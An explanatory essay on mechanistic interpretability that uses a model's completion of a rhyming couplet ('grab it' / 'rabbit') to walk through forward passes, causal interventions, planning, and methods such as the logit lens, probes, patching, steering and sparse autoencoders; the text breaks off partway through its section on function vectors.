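# How a language model's activations cause its output, with the writing of a poem as the example

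## From a prompt to a poem: what the weights tell us and what they do not

A language model is a computer program that takes in a text and computes how likely each possible word or word fragment is to come next. It can write an article, a piece of code or a poem by repeatedly adding one of these pieces and running on the longer text. Its behaviour depends on billions of numbers, called weights, which an automatic training procedure adjusts until the program predicts real text well. Nobody can tell just by looking at the weights why the program wrote one word rather than another that would also have fitted. Mechanistic interpretability is the research field that tries to find out, by working back from a trained model to the steps that produce its output.

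Rhyming couplets have become a common test case in the field. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) prompted Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic, with the heading "A rhyming couplet:" followed by the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it,". The model continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". "Rabbit" rhymes with "grab it" and makes sense after "carrot". Why did the model write it?

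### The forward pass

A small separate program, the tokenizer, first cuts the prompt into tokens: words, parts of words, punctuation marks and line breaks. If every word stays whole, the couplet prompt comes to 16 tokens, and the last of them is the line break after "grab it,". (Some tokenizers merge the comma and the line break into one token.)

The model then carries out a forward pass, a fixed sequence of calculations that leads from the tokens to a prediction. Nearly all current language models are transformers, and *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the transformer's forward pass in a way that is useful for finding explanations. Each token in the vocabulary has its own vector, a list of perhaps several thousand numbers. The model puts the vector for "carrot" at the position of "carrot", and does the same for the other 15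 tokens. At each position, this vector is the start of the residual stream. Every layer takes the current vector, computes something from it and adds the result back in, so at any depth the residual stream is the original vector plus everything the layers so far have added.

A typical layer has two parts. Attention moves information from earlier token positions to later ones, and it does so through several heads that work side by side. For each position, a head scores how well every earlier position matches it, turns the scores into shares that sum to one, and mixes information from those positions in those proportions. In symbols, the head adds to position $i$ the vector

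$$h(x)_i = W_O \sum_{j \le i} A_{ij}\, W_V\, x_j$$

where $x_j$ is the residual stream at position $j$, $A_{ij}$ is the share that position $i$ gives to position $j$, and $W_V$ and $W_O$ are matrices of weights. At the line break, for instance, a head could give most of its share to "it" and copy over something about how that word sounds.

The other part of the layer is the MLP (multi-layer perceptron), which processes each position separately. It multiplies the residual stream $x$ by a matrix to get the values of several thousand neurons, applies a simple nonlinear function $f$ to each value, and multiplies the results by a second matrix to get back to the size of the residual stream. The output is $W_{out}\, f(W_{in}\, x)$. According to Elhage and colleagues, an MLP typically has four neurons for every number in the residual stream.

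After the last layer, the model multiplies the vector at the final position by one more matrix, the unembedding, which has a row for every token in the vocabulary. This gives each token a score, called its logit. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by raising $e$ to the power of each logit and dividing by the sum of the results. A program then picks a token, either at random according to these probabilities or, as Lindsey and colleagues did, by always taking the most likely one. At the line break, the most likely token was "His". The program appends "His" to the text and runs the model again on all 17 tokens, which gives "hunger". The seventh pass produces "rabbit", at the position of "starving".

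Each position can attend only to itself and earlier positions, so adding "His" doesn't change the activations before it. The activations at the line break therefore stay the same while the model writes the second line, and every later position can draw on them. If the model computed anything at the line break about how the second line should end, it could use the result in all six remaining passes.

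### Weights, activations and how many there are

The matrices in these formulas consist of weights. Training sets the weights, and they are then the same for every prompt. The model uses them to compute activations from each prompt, including the residual stream, the attention shares, the values of the neurons, and the logits.

Some developers publish everything used to make their models. In *Olmo 3*, Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) released models with 7 billion and 32 billion weights, along with the training data, code and snapshots taken during training. We can see what goes into producing one token at the smaller size by considering a plain transformer with 32 layers, a residual stream of 4,096 numbers, four neurons per layer for each of those numbers, and a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens.

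| Part | Weights | Activations at one token position |
|---|---|---|
| Attention, one layer | 4 × 4,096² ≈ 67 million | 4 × 4,096 = 16,384 |
| MLP, one layer | 8 × 4,096² ≈ 134 million | 4 × 4,096 = 16,384 |
| Residual stream, after attention and after the MLP | none | 2 × 4,096 = 8,192 |
| All 32 layers | ≈ 6.4 billion | ≈ 1.3 million |

The table of token vectors and the unembedding add about 0.4 billion weights each, for a total of some 7.3 billion. At each position, the model uses every weight in one multiplication, except for the token vectors, where the program just looks up a row. That makes about 6.9 billion multiplications per token. Matching positions against each other in attention adds only a few million more when the text is this short. By the time the model produces "rabbit", it has processed 22 positions, performing close to 150 billion multiplications and computing about 30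 million activations.

Real designs differ from the plain one. *ArchSpace* (2026) describes a Qwen3.5 design in which only one layer in four uses full attention and the other three use Gated DeltaNet. Such changes matter a good deal for tracing information from one position to another, but they don't change the order of magnitude of the number of computations per word. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) likewise puts that number in the billions.

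### What the complete record leaves out

Anyone who has the weights can repeat the pass on the same software and hardware, get the same numbers, and inspect any of them. (A different machine may round the last digits differently, which can occasionally change which of two closely matched tokens is chosen.) Quanta Magazine's *Why Language Models Are So Hard To Understand* points out that a neuroscientist would need a perfect map of a brain and an electrode on every neuron to have the same access. The article adds that the numbers do not amount to an explanation.

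Gyges, in *Do we understand how neural networks work?*, discusses a poem about bees that a model wrote on request. Gyges can say that the model wrote a poem because someone asked for one, and that it can write about bees because its training data include poems and writing about bees. But Gyges cannot say how the matrices led to that particular poem, because each word depends on every word of the request, the words already written, a little randomness and billions of weights. Trott, in *Is ChatGPT "grown, not made"?*, attributes the difficulty to a gap between levels of description. Researchers can describe in general what attention does, and they can write out the exact arithmetic for a given input, but they cannot tell from either which behaviour a particular head serves.

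An explanation of why the model wrote "rabbit" would have to be much shorter than the full record of 30 million numbers. It would identify intermediate steps, for example that the model represented the sound of "grab it", brought up words with that sound, and favoured one that goes with carrots. It would also predict what happens if a step changes, for example that some other rhyme should appear if the link to carrots is removed. And it should apply to other first lines. The full record covers only one prompt, so a question about a new prompt requires running the model again, which produces another 30 million numbers.

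### What counts as a cause

Nearly all of those numbers feed into later ones, so in a loose sense they all caused "rabbit". Interpretability experiments use a stricter notion of cause, which is roughly that if C is a cause of E, then changing C in the right way changes E. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* explains this notion at length.

The encyclopedia illustrates "the right way" with a barometer. Its reading falls before a storm because low air pressure causes both, so pushing the needle down by hand does not affect the weather. Similarly, suppose some activation at the line break is high whenever the second line is going to end in "rabbit". The activation may help cause that ending, or the word "carrot" could raise the activation and, by a separate route, make "rabbit" more likely. Observing more couplets may never distinguish these two cases, but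 overwriting the activation and letting the rest of the pass run will. The computer scientist Judea Pearl writes the probability of $Y$ when one observes the value $x$ as $P(Y \mid X = x)$, and its probability when one sets that value as $P(Y \mid do(X = x))$.

To count as a proper intervention, a change to X must override whatever normally determines X and affect the outcome only through X. It must also not result from anything that influences the outcome by another route, and it must leave the outcome's other causes unchanged. An experimenter can easily override an activation by writing a new value into the computer's memory, but it is hard to leave everything else unchanged. The residual stream at one position encodes many pieces of information in the same few thousand numbers, so a change meant to alter only "rabbit" may also disturb something about hunger or animals. Quanta Magazine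 reports that when researchers switched off part of a model, other parts sometimes took over its function, so an intervention with no visible effect does not prove that the part did nothing in the normal run.

The size of an effect is the outcome with X set to $x$ minus the outcome with X set to $x'$, under the same background conditions. For the couplet, the outcome could be the logit of "rabbit", $x$ the value the activation really had, and $x'$ either zero or the activation's value on some other prompt. An activation has no single effect on "rabbit", because the difference can change with the choice of $x'$ and with the first line of the couplet, which is part of the background.

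### "Rabbit" rather than what?

The outcome needs a comparison too. Somebody who asks why the model wrote "rabbit" may be wondering why it did not write "habit", which rhymes with "grab it" just as well. Here the arithmetic helps. Since the residual stream is a running sum, the gap between the two logits at the last position is a sum as well, with one term for the original token vector and one for each head and MLP:

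$$\ell_{rabbit} - \ell_{habit} = \sum_k (u_{rabbit} - u_{habit}) \cdot c_k$$

Here $c_k$ is what part $k$ added to the stream and $u$ is a token's row in the unembedding, up to a rescaling that multiplies all terms alike. The odds of "rabbit" against "habit" are $e$ to the power of this gap. A head that favours any word with the right sound raises both logits by about the same amount and all but vanishes from the sum. What is left, presumably, are the parts that favour an animal after "starving" or that bring in the carrot. (The sum covers only the final step, because each $c_k$ depends on earlier activations in turn.)

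If we instead ask why the line ends in a rhyme at all, the answer is the parts that the previous comparison left out. We would now naturally compare the rhyming word with one that doesn't rhyme, like "wolf", or compare the prompt with one whose heading asks for a diary entry instead of a couplet.

Lindsey and colleagues give a clear example of this with another prompt, which asks for the capital of the state containing Dallas. The model answers "Austin". When they suppressed activity that represented Dallas, the model named other state capitals. When they suppressed activity that promoted naming a capital, it gave words that were not capitals. Both kinds of activity helped cause "Austin", but the first explains why the model named Austin rather than Sacramento, and the second explains why it named a capital at all. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, found the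 same pattern in a model's choice between "a" and "an". The units that favored "an" over "a" accounted for only a small part of the total influence on the output, and they suspect that much of the rest came from units that promote both articles.

To explain why the model wrote a poem instead of a refusal, we have to look at the line break, where the reply could still have opened with an apology. By the time the model reaches "starving", that possibility has passed. Anthropic reports that Claude declines factual questions by default, and that activity connected with familiar names inhibits this default. This finding is about questions such as who Michael Jordan is, so it does not transfer directly to couplets, but it suggests that the model may have written verse partly because something that would have produced a refusal stayed inactive. On the interventionist view, such an absence counts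 as a cause, just as a plant can die because the gardener did not water it.

### Planning and improvisation

*Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (Nainani, Watts and colleagues, 2025) uses this same couplet to distinguish two strategies, which differ in when the model chooses the rhyming word, here "rabbit". A model that improvises produces the second line token by token and chooses a rhyming word only at the final position. A model that plans chooses the rhyming word in advance and produces the tokens before it so that the line ends with that word.

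A model that plans ahead and one that does not can look identical from the outside. Even a classifier that accurately predicts a later word from earlier activations does not show that the model is planning. Hanna and Ameisen point out that a model printing 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on has a very predictable future without planning anything, and that a classifier can pick up information the model never uses. They therefore require two causal conditions. In forward planning, an internal representation of a later word causes the model to produce that word, more than one token ahead. In backward planning, the same representation causes the model to produce a context that the word fits into. Their example "The capital of Texas is Austin" may involve only forward planning. A model may represent Austin as early as the word "Texas" and depend on that representation to write "Austin" later. But "is" would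 have come next whatever the capital was, so the sentence is not evidence of backward planning.

In *What's the plan?*, Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) use the same pair of terms a little more loosely. Under their definition, the early representation need only encode some property of the later word, such as its ending in "-ight". The test of Nainani and colleagues requires a representation of the particular word, and suppressing that representation must both remove the word from the line and change what leads up to it. A model that represents a sound early, shapes its line to fit that sound and picks the actual word at the end therefore counts as planning for Maar and colleagues but could fail the stricter test. Because the definitions differ, two groups could agree on every measurement of the same model and still disagree about whether it plans.

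If the model improvises, its activations at the line break may well encode the sound to match, because later positions have to get it from somewhere. They should not contain a representation of "rabbit" that the rest of the line depends on, so interfering with "rabbit" there should not change "His hunger was like a starving". Intervening at "starving", just before the rhyme, would be the way to change the ending.

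If the model plans at the line break, then "rabbit", or a few candidates including it, should be active there before the model produces "His". Suppressing "rabbit" should change the last word and also some of the words before it, since a line ending in "habit" would not need to mention a starving animal. Replacing "rabbit" with a different word should produce a line that leads sensibly to that word.

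A new final word after interference at the line break is weak evidence for a plan, because an improvising model might also change its ending if the interference damaged its record of the sound. A change in the words leading up to the ending is much stronger evidence. A negative result from an experiment confined to the line break would not rule out a plan, since the plan could be at "it" or form only at "like a".

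None of this requires the model to have intentions or to deliberate. Maar and colleagues mention the objection that a system that spends a constant amount of time on each token cannot be reasoning in any principled way. They reply that models could still use simple, heuristic planning, as people do when they speak, and that rhyming does not require much more than that.

### Is the recipe already an explanation?

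Some people think the important things about language models are already known, and a reviewer criticised Trott's manuscript on the models' inner mechanisms for that reason. Lillicrap and Kording (2019), in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, argue more carefully that people understand the recipe for a network, meaning the architecture, the objective and the learning rule, but not how the trained network does its work. The recipe fits on a few pages, students can learn it, and engineers can vary it to build other systems that work. Someone who had no idea how training works could do little with a finished set of weights beyond the task it already performs. Lillicrap and Kording advise neuroscientists to study how the brain learns rather than how it computes.

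The recipe explains why a model can rhyme at all, since its training data contains so much verse, but it doesn't settle how the model does it. According to *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning* (2026), an architecture defines a set of networks that share a structure and differ in their weights, and training searches that set for one that predicts well. The set can include both networks that plan their rhymes and networks that improvise them, and the objective rewards the right next token however the network arrives at it. Anthropic's researchers knew Claude's recipe as well as anyone and guessed that Claude improvised its rhymes, but Lindsey and colleagues then found evidence that Claude 3.5 Haiku plans them.

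Lillicrap and Kording also make an argument that is harder to answer. They argue that understanding requires a compact description, which some abilities may not have. Three rules are enough to play tic-tac-toe without losing, but nobody has found anything comparable for Go. A network that handles language has also learned a great many facts about the world that do not follow from any rule. Gyges similarly suspects that if a network wastes nothing, the only correct explanation of what it does would be the entire network.

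This may well be true of a description that has to do everything the network does, but explaining one word is a smaller job. Lillicrap and Kording allow that a simplified model of how a brain controls eye movements could be useful for prediction, even if no such model could stand in for the brain. An explanation of why the model wrote "rabbit" has to cover rhymes, couplets and the association between rabbits and carrots, but it can ignore what the same weights contain about unrelated subjects such as tax law.

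## 2020 to 2024: the first ways of reading and changing activations

### The logit lens

Explaining even one word of the poem requires a way to tell what the activations between prompt and output represent. In *interpreting GPT* (2020), the blogger nostalgebraist proposed a method called the logit lens, which needs very little computation. A model normally applies its unembedding only after the last layer. But the residual stream has the same size at every layer, so the unembedding can also be applied earlier, say after layer 12, and the resulting logits turned into probabilities. These show which tokens the model would favour if the remaining layers added nothing.

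Nostalgebraist tried this on a 48-layer version of OpenAI's GPT-2. The earliest layers often gave nonsense, later ones gave words of roughly the right kind, and by the middle of the network the model's final prediction usually ranked near the top. For example, when the text reached "model with 175", the model's early prediction was "million" and its final prediction was a comma, but the text continued with "billion".

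The lens works because each layer only adds to the stream, which tends to keep the vectors in one format. But Nostalgebraist pointed out that a network could rotate its vectors at every layer and still compute the same output, in which case the lens would show gibberish. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) reported that the lens failed on two families of models, BLOOM and GPT-Neo. The paper's replacement, the tuned lens, learns a separate conversion for each layer.

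If "rabbit" appears high on the list at some layer, the residual stream there already points towards "rabbit", though later layers may overwrite this information or never use it. If "rabbit" does not appear, that is even weaker evidence that the model is not representing the word. Nostalgebraist gave GPT-2 a text that used the phrase "when people say plasma" and then began the same phrase again. The model repeated "plasma", but the word stayed far down the list until the last few layers. The model must have kept some record of the word in a form that the lens does not show.

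The logit lens is still in use. *PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026) presents a browser tool built around it for people with no training in machine learning. At a workshop the team held beforehand, a philosophy student tried the lens on a "roses are red" verse and found the tokens "uu" and "aroo" in the middle layers, before the final rhyming word. The model seems to have represented the sound before the word. However, this was a single prompt, and the student was reading the position where the rhyme was due, so a model that chooses its rhyme only when it reaches that position could produce the same pattern.

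### Probes

The sound of a word isn't a token, so the logit lens can show it only indirectly. Researchers can use probes, which date back to about 2015, to look for any property they can label. To build a probe for rhyme, a researcher would collect a few thousand first lines, label each with its ending sound, run the model on them, and save one layer's activations at the line break. The researcher would then train a small classifier to predict the label from the saved activations, leaving the language model unchanged, and test the classifier on new lines.

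Suppose the probe gets 88% of the new lines right. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, explains why this number means little on its own. Probes extract a good deal of information even from models with random weights, so the baseline for a fair comparison is often well above chance. A complex probe can also memorise which words go with which labels. To control for this, Hewitt and Liang proposed giving every word a random label, training the probe again, and subtracting the second accuracy from the first. This difference tends to stay large for linear probes but not for more complex ones.

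A probe that passes these checks shows that the information is present in the activations, but not that the model uses it, because the procedure doesn't involve the model's output. Belinkov describes an experiment in which the training data made a property useless for the model's task, but a probe could still learn to predict that property from the model's activations.

Researchers and companies still use probes. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) cites a system at Rakuten that uses them to detect personal data.

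### Ablation

To find out whether a model uses an activation, an experimenter has to change it. The crudest way is ablation, which replaces an activation, such as the output of an attention head, with zeros while the model runs on a prompt. The later layers then run on the altered value. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) note in *How to use and interpret activation patching* that zero has no special meaning for an activation, and they consider its average over many texts a slightly more principled replacement.

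If "rabbit" disappears after an ablation, the model's output depended on something in that activation. That might have been the rhyme, or that the text is in English, or that it is a poem. An ablation can also push the model into a state that no real text produces, which may change the output for reasons that have little to do with rhyming.

If the model still writes "rabbit" after researchers ablate an activation, that activation may still have mattered. In a much-studied test, GPT-2 Small reads that Mary and John went to the store and that "John gave a bottle of milk to", and should continue with "Mary". Certain heads copy the name to the end of the sentence. When researchers ablate one of them, a backup head that normally does little partly takes over. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a study in which the backup made up for about 70% of the lost effect, so some of the damage was still visible.

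Researchers still routinely use ablation in 2026, often on something narrower than a whole head. Lindsey and colleagues used a targeted form of it when they suppressed the activity that represented Dallas.

### Activation patching, with one word changed

Activation patching, used on language models since around 2020, replaces an activation with one from another prompt. This lets researchers change one piece of information and leave most of the others alone. For example, Heimersheim and Nanda use the prompts "The Colosseum is in" and "The Louvre is in".

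1. Run the model on "The Louvre is in" and save its activations. The model predicts "Paris".
2. Run it on "The Colosseum is in". The model predicts "Rome". Record the logit of "Rome" minus the logit of "Paris".
3. Run "The Colosseum is in" again, but at one chosen layer and position, replace the residual stream with the saved one from the Louvre prompt. Let the remaining layers run as usual.
4. Measure the difference between the logits again, and repeat for the other layers and positions.

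To take invented numbers, suppose the difference is 4 for the Colosseum and −4 for the Louvre. A patch that brings it from 4 to 0 has moved the output half of the way to the Louvre's. (In practice the two words should take up the same number of tokens, or the experimenter has to decide how to line them up. Lincroft and colleagues mention that one Llama model splits "Colosseum" into four.)

Some of the results follow from the architecture. A patch at "The" does nothing, since that position comes before the prompts differ. A patch at the landmark before the first layer is equivalent to changing the word, so the model outputs "Paris". A patch at "in" after the last layer also gives "Paris", because the prediction is computed from that vector. The experimenter learns where the switch happens. If patches at the landmark stop producing "Paris" around layer 15 and patches at "in" start producing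 it there, then attention moved the relevant information from the landmark to "in" at about that layer.

Both prompts are English sentences about where a landmark is, so the experiment cannot find the parts of the model that deal with English or with locations in general, because those parts do the same thing in both runs. Pairing the Colosseum prompt with an Italian version would find the parts that deal with language instead. For the couplet, changing "grab" to "eat" would find mainly the parts that deal with sound, and changing "carrot" to "coin" would find mainly those that deal with meaning.

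The direction of the patch matters as well. Copying an activation from a run that shows some behaviour into one that doesn't tests whether the activation is sufficient to restore the behaviour, and copying in the other direction tests whether it is necessary. Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate the difference with an imaginary circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron there responds to the two words together. Copying the head's output from the normal run into a run on two random words does not produce "Prize", because "Peace" is still missing. Copying the neuron's output does, because the neuron has already combined the two words. Testing only for sufficiency would therefore miss the head, even though corrupting either output in the normal run removes "Prize".

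Patching is still a standard method. In Lincroft and colleagues' browser tool, users patch by dragging a cell from one prompt's grid onto another's.

### Steering

In steering, the experimenter adds something to an activation instead of replacing it. Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering*, start with a pair of prompts such as "Love" and "Hate". They run the model on each, record the residual stream at the same layer, and subtract one from the other. While the model processes a new prompt, they add the difference back in at that layer, multiplied by a chosen strength $c$:

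$$h \leftarrow h + c\,(h_{love} - h_{hate})$$

Adding this vector changed a model's continuation of "I hate you because" from an insult to a declaration of love. Adding a vector for weddings at the best layer of GPT-2-XL made the model mention weddings in over 90% of its completions, compared with about 2% normally.

This shows that adding the direction can push the output towards a topic, but not that the model uses the same direction when it writes about weddings unprompted. The experimenter chooses how strongly to add the direction, and can make it stronger than it ever is naturally. Similarly, if adding a "rabbit" vector at the line break in a poem makes the next line end in "rabbit", the model can respond to such a vector, but it may not have had one there before. Research on steering continues, and *Fine-Grained Activation Steering* (2026), for example, aims to get the same effects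 from smaller changes.

### Why researchers stopped reading single neurons

All these methods need a unit to read or change. A whole layer at one position carries too much information at once, and the obvious smaller unit is the neuron. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) studied an image classifier and found that many neurons had a clear meaning, such as a curve at a particular angle. But one neuron responded to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs, with no visible feature that all three share. Such neurons, called polysemantic, make connections hard to interpret. If two connected neurons have five meanings each, the single weight between them stands for 25 possible relationships.

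Language models seem worse in this respect. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* cites a study of a small language model whose neurons each responded to an average of 3.6 identifiable patterns.

Olah and colleagues also found one way such a neuron can form. One layer of their classifier had a neuron for cars, and the next layer spread the car signal over several neurons that mostly detected dogs. They called this superposition and suggested that it lets the model use fewer neurons. As long as cars and dogs rarely appear together, later layers can still distinguish them.

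Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, turned this into a general hypothesis and tested it on tiny networks. One of these networks had to squeeze five inputs, each standing for a concept, into two numbers and then recover all five. In symbols, it computes

$$y = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^{T}Wx + b)$$

where $x$ is the list of inputs, $W$ gives each input a direction in the two-dimensional space, $b$ is a list of constants, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. When most inputs were active at once, the network kept the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the other three. When each input was absent 90% of the time, it kept all five and arranged their directions as a regular pentagon.

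When the directions for five concepts form a pentagon, neighbouring directions are 72 degrees apart. If one concept is active with strength 1, the readings are cos 72° ≈ 0.31 for its two neighbours and −0.81 for the other two. ReLU removes the negative readings, and a small negative constant removes the 0.31s. But if two concepts that are not neighbours are active together, the reading for each is only 0.19, while the reading for the absent concept between them is 0.62. This error is large, so the arrangement works well only if such pairs are rare.

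A space with $n$ dimensions has at most $n$ directions that are all at exact right angles to each other, but the number of directions that can be almost at right angles grows exponentially with $n$. So a residual stream of 4,096 numbers could hold many more than 4,096 concepts. Because each concept would be spread over many numbers, looking at the numbers one by one would reveal very little.

Elhage and colleagues said it was very unclear how much of this carries over to real networks. Researchers still study the toy model, for instance in *Emergent phases of superposition* (2026). But the case against reading neurons is less settled than it once seemed. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that MLP neurons are as sparse a basis as the learned features researchers had used instead.

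### Sparse autoencoders

If concepts are directions and only a few are active at a time, it may be possible to recover the directions from a large collection of activations. Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, did this for two small language models with 70 million and 410 million weights. A sparse autoencoder is a second, much simpler network that takes one activation vector $x$ and tries to rebuild it from a few pieces:

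$$c = \mathrm{ReLU}(Mx + b), \qquad \hat{x} = M^{T}c$$

Each row of $M$ is a direction, which they call a feature, and there are more rows than numbers in $x$. The list $c$ says how strongly each feature is active. Multiplying by $M^{T}$ adds up the active directions in those amounts to give the reconstruction $\hat{x}$. Training adjusts $M$ and $b$ to make this loss as small as possible:

$$\mathcal{L}(x) = \lVert x - \hat{x}\rVert_2^2 + \alpha \lVert c\rVert_1$$

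The first term is the squared error of the reconstruction. The second is the sum of the feature activations, multiplied by a constant $\alpha$, and it pushes most of them to zero. A larger $\alpha$ leaves fewer features active and makes the reconstruction worse. Training could lower the second term without setting more activations to zero, by making the activations tiny and the directions very long, so Cunningham and colleagues fix the length of every direction.

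The loss does not measure meaning, so someone has to work out afterwards what each feature represents. Here GPT-4 read passages on which a feature was active, wrote a description, and used it to predict the feature's activity on other text. The feature's score was the correlation between its predicted and actual activity. On average the features scored higher than individual numbers of the residual stream, random directions and principal components, although the advantage was minimal in the final layer. Many descriptions were still poor. Of the first five features in one dictionary, the best scored 0.57 and the worst −0.11. One of the clearest features was active only on apostrophes, and removing it mainly lowered the logit of "s", as one would expect from words like "let's".

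A successful reconstruction shows that a short list of directions can replace most of the activation, but it doesn't prove that the language model computes with those directions. A different $\alpha$ or a larger dictionary would give a different list. Sparse autoencoders are still widely used. *Navigating the Concept Space of Language Models* (2026) describes them as a scalable way to split up activations. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026), a critical survey, examines whether they recover real features and how useful the results are.

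### Changing a fact away from where it is stored

By 2023, researchers often tested a claim about where a model stores information by intervening there and checking whether the output changed as predicted. Two papers from that year showed how this test can go wrong.

*Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) examined a method for rewriting facts in a model. Its inventors had located facts with a form of patching called causal tracing. For a prompt about the city where the Space Needle is, they added random noise to the vectors for "Space Needle", which in one example lowered the probability of "Seattle" from 0.923 to 0.001. They then restored the original activations in a few layers at a time. The layers that made "Seattle" likely again when restored were supposedly the ones that held the fact. The early and middle MLPs had large effects on average, so the inventors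 edited the weights there to make the model give a different answer.

If this reasoning is right, an edit should work best on facts that tracing locates at the edited layer. Hase and colleagues tested this on 652 facts in GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights. At layer 6, the layer usually edited, the correlation between the tracing effect and the success of the edit was −0.13, and at most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer accounted for 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing result raised this only to 94.8%. Edits worked well at almost every layer, including those where tracing found little sign of the fact.

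They also looked for a connection using other kinds of edit, such as erasing a fact or strengthening it. Even the variant most like tracing, which forced the right answer out of a noisy prompt, gained only about 3 percentage points from the tracing results. They suggest that many layers could store a given fact, and that an edit at one layer can override what the others have contributed. They still think tracing can show where information is carried during a normal run, but they consider that a different question from where a change would be most effective. They caution that they tested only simple facts, on models no larger than GPT-J.

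Likewise, an experimenter who makes the model write "habit" by changing its activations at the line break has shown that the rhyme can be changed there, but the model may normally choose the rhyme somewhere else.

### Waking a dormant pathway

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, found a related problem with patches that change only one direction within an activation. They demonstrated it with a network that copies a number $x$ to its output through three hidden units with the values $(x, 0, x)$. The output is 0 times the first unit, plus 2 times the second, plus 1 times the third. Only the third unit carries $x$ to the output, because the first, which also varies with the input, is multiplied by 0, and the second is always zero.

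Patching along the direction halfway between the first two units, from a run with input 5 into a run with input 1, changes the hidden values from $(1, 0, 1)$ to $(3, 2, 1)$, and the output is $2 \times 2 + 1 = 5$. The patch works perfectly because it takes the difference between the runs from the disconnected unit and transfers part of it to the dormant one. This makes it look as if the direction carried the input.

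Makelov and colleagues then looked for the same effect in GPT-2 Small on the task with Mary and John. They searched automatically for directions that, when patched, make the model act as if the two names had swapped places. They did this in an MLP that earlier work had found unimportant for the task and in the residual stream nearby.

| What they patched | Reduction in the lead of the right name | Answers that flipped |
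|---|---|---|
| The whole MLP | −8% | 0.0% |
| One direction in the MLP | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same direction, minus its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| One direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same direction, minus its disconnected part | 127.5% | 63.1% |

The lead is the difference between the logits of the two names, and a reduction of more than 100% means that the wrong name is now ahead on average. Replacing one direction inside the MLP nearly halved the lead, even though replacing the whole MLP did not help the wrong name at all. Removing the disconnected part of that direction eliminated most of its effect. The direction in the residual stream kept nearly all of its effect after the same removal, so Makelov and colleagues regard it as a real success. They also show that editing a fact in the weights is roughly equivalent to patching one direction, so an edit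 can work by activating a dormant pathway even if the fact was never stored there. This may be why Hase and colleagues could edit facts almost anywhere.

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, object that the test for an illusion also rejects good explanations. In the three-unit network, everyone agrees that the third unit carries the signal, but the output weights also cancel out part of its direction. Without that part, the patch from 5 into 1 gives 1.8 instead of 5, so the test would classify the third unit as an illusion. They argue that such overlaps are a normal part of how networks represent things. They also point out that the patch in the MLP flipped at most 4.2% of answers, which they interpret as finding nothing.

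The first objection seems right to me as a point about the test: losing the disconnected part cannot by itself convict a direction.

The whole-MLP patch is stronger evidence, because it had no useful effect even though it included that direction. Makelov and colleagues accept that the MLP might contain two directions that both carry the names' positions and normally cancel out, but they find it implausible that so many MLPs would. They also defend counting partial effects, since three components that each removed half of the lead would together change the answer. Whether or not "illusion" is the right word, a direction chosen by a search for its effect on the output needs further support, such as evidence of which parts of the model write to it and which read from it.

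### Representations without a chain

The task with Mary and John was one of the few cases where researchers had such evidence, because in 2022 Wang and colleagues had traced by hand how GPT-2 Small does it. According to the summary by Makelov and colleagues, attention heads in layers 7 and 8 signal the position of the repeated name, and heads in layers 9 to 11 use this signal to attend to the other name and copy it to the end. This does describe a chain of steps, but the steps are mostly whole attention heads, and the chain covers only one type of sentence with two possible answers.

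Sparse autoencoders gave researchers finer units, called features, and Cunningham and colleagues made an early attempt to connect them. They started from a feature that predicts a closing parenthesis and looked for the features in earlier layers that activate it. However, an autoencoder only describes the activations at one place, not how an MLP turns one set of features into the next. Transcoders, a later variant, were designed to describe that step.

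In 2024, a researcher could have used the logit lens to look for "rabbit" at the line break, trained a probe for the sound of "grab it", and patched or steered the activations to get a different ending. Even if all these experiments had succeeded, they would not have shown which units carried information about the sound forward, which ones used it to produce candidate words, or how "carrot" helped make "rabbit" more likely than "habit".

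## 2023 to early 2025: what activations reveal about the task and about text not yet written

We can ask why the model wrote verse at all, as well as why the couplet ends in "rabbit". The heading "A rhyming couplet:" had to influence a line that began seven tokens before its rhyme. In a chat, an instruction like "write a poem" may have to influence hundreds of tokens. Between 2023 and early 2025, researchers found vectors that make a model carry out a particular task. They also found that activations often contain information about text the model has yet to write, but they mostly did not test whether the model used that information.

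### A task as a vector

A prompt can set a task without naming it. A capable model continues "hot: cold, tall: short, big:" with "small", so something in its activations must reflect that the task is to give opposites. Todd, Li and colleagues tried to isolate this part of the activations in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models* (2023). In a crude first attempt, they averaged GPT-J's residual stream at the last token over many prompts with examples of opposites. They then added this average at layer 12 while the model processed a new word with no examples, and GPT-J gave the word's opposite 24.3% of the time.

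They got a better vector by finding out which attention heads mattered:

1. Run the model on prompts with proper examples of a task, and average each head's output at the last token.
2. Shuffle the answers in the examples, so that they no longer show what the task is.
3. Run the model on a shuffled prompt, but replace one head's output with its average from step 1. Record how much the probability of the right answer rises.
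4. Repeat this for every head and many tasks, and keep the heads with the largest average effect.

GPT-J has 448 heads, and Todd and colleagues kept ten. In the examples, these heads attended mainly to the answers. The function vector for a task $t$ is the sum of their average outputs,

$$v_t = \sum_{a \in A} \bar{a}^{\,t}$$

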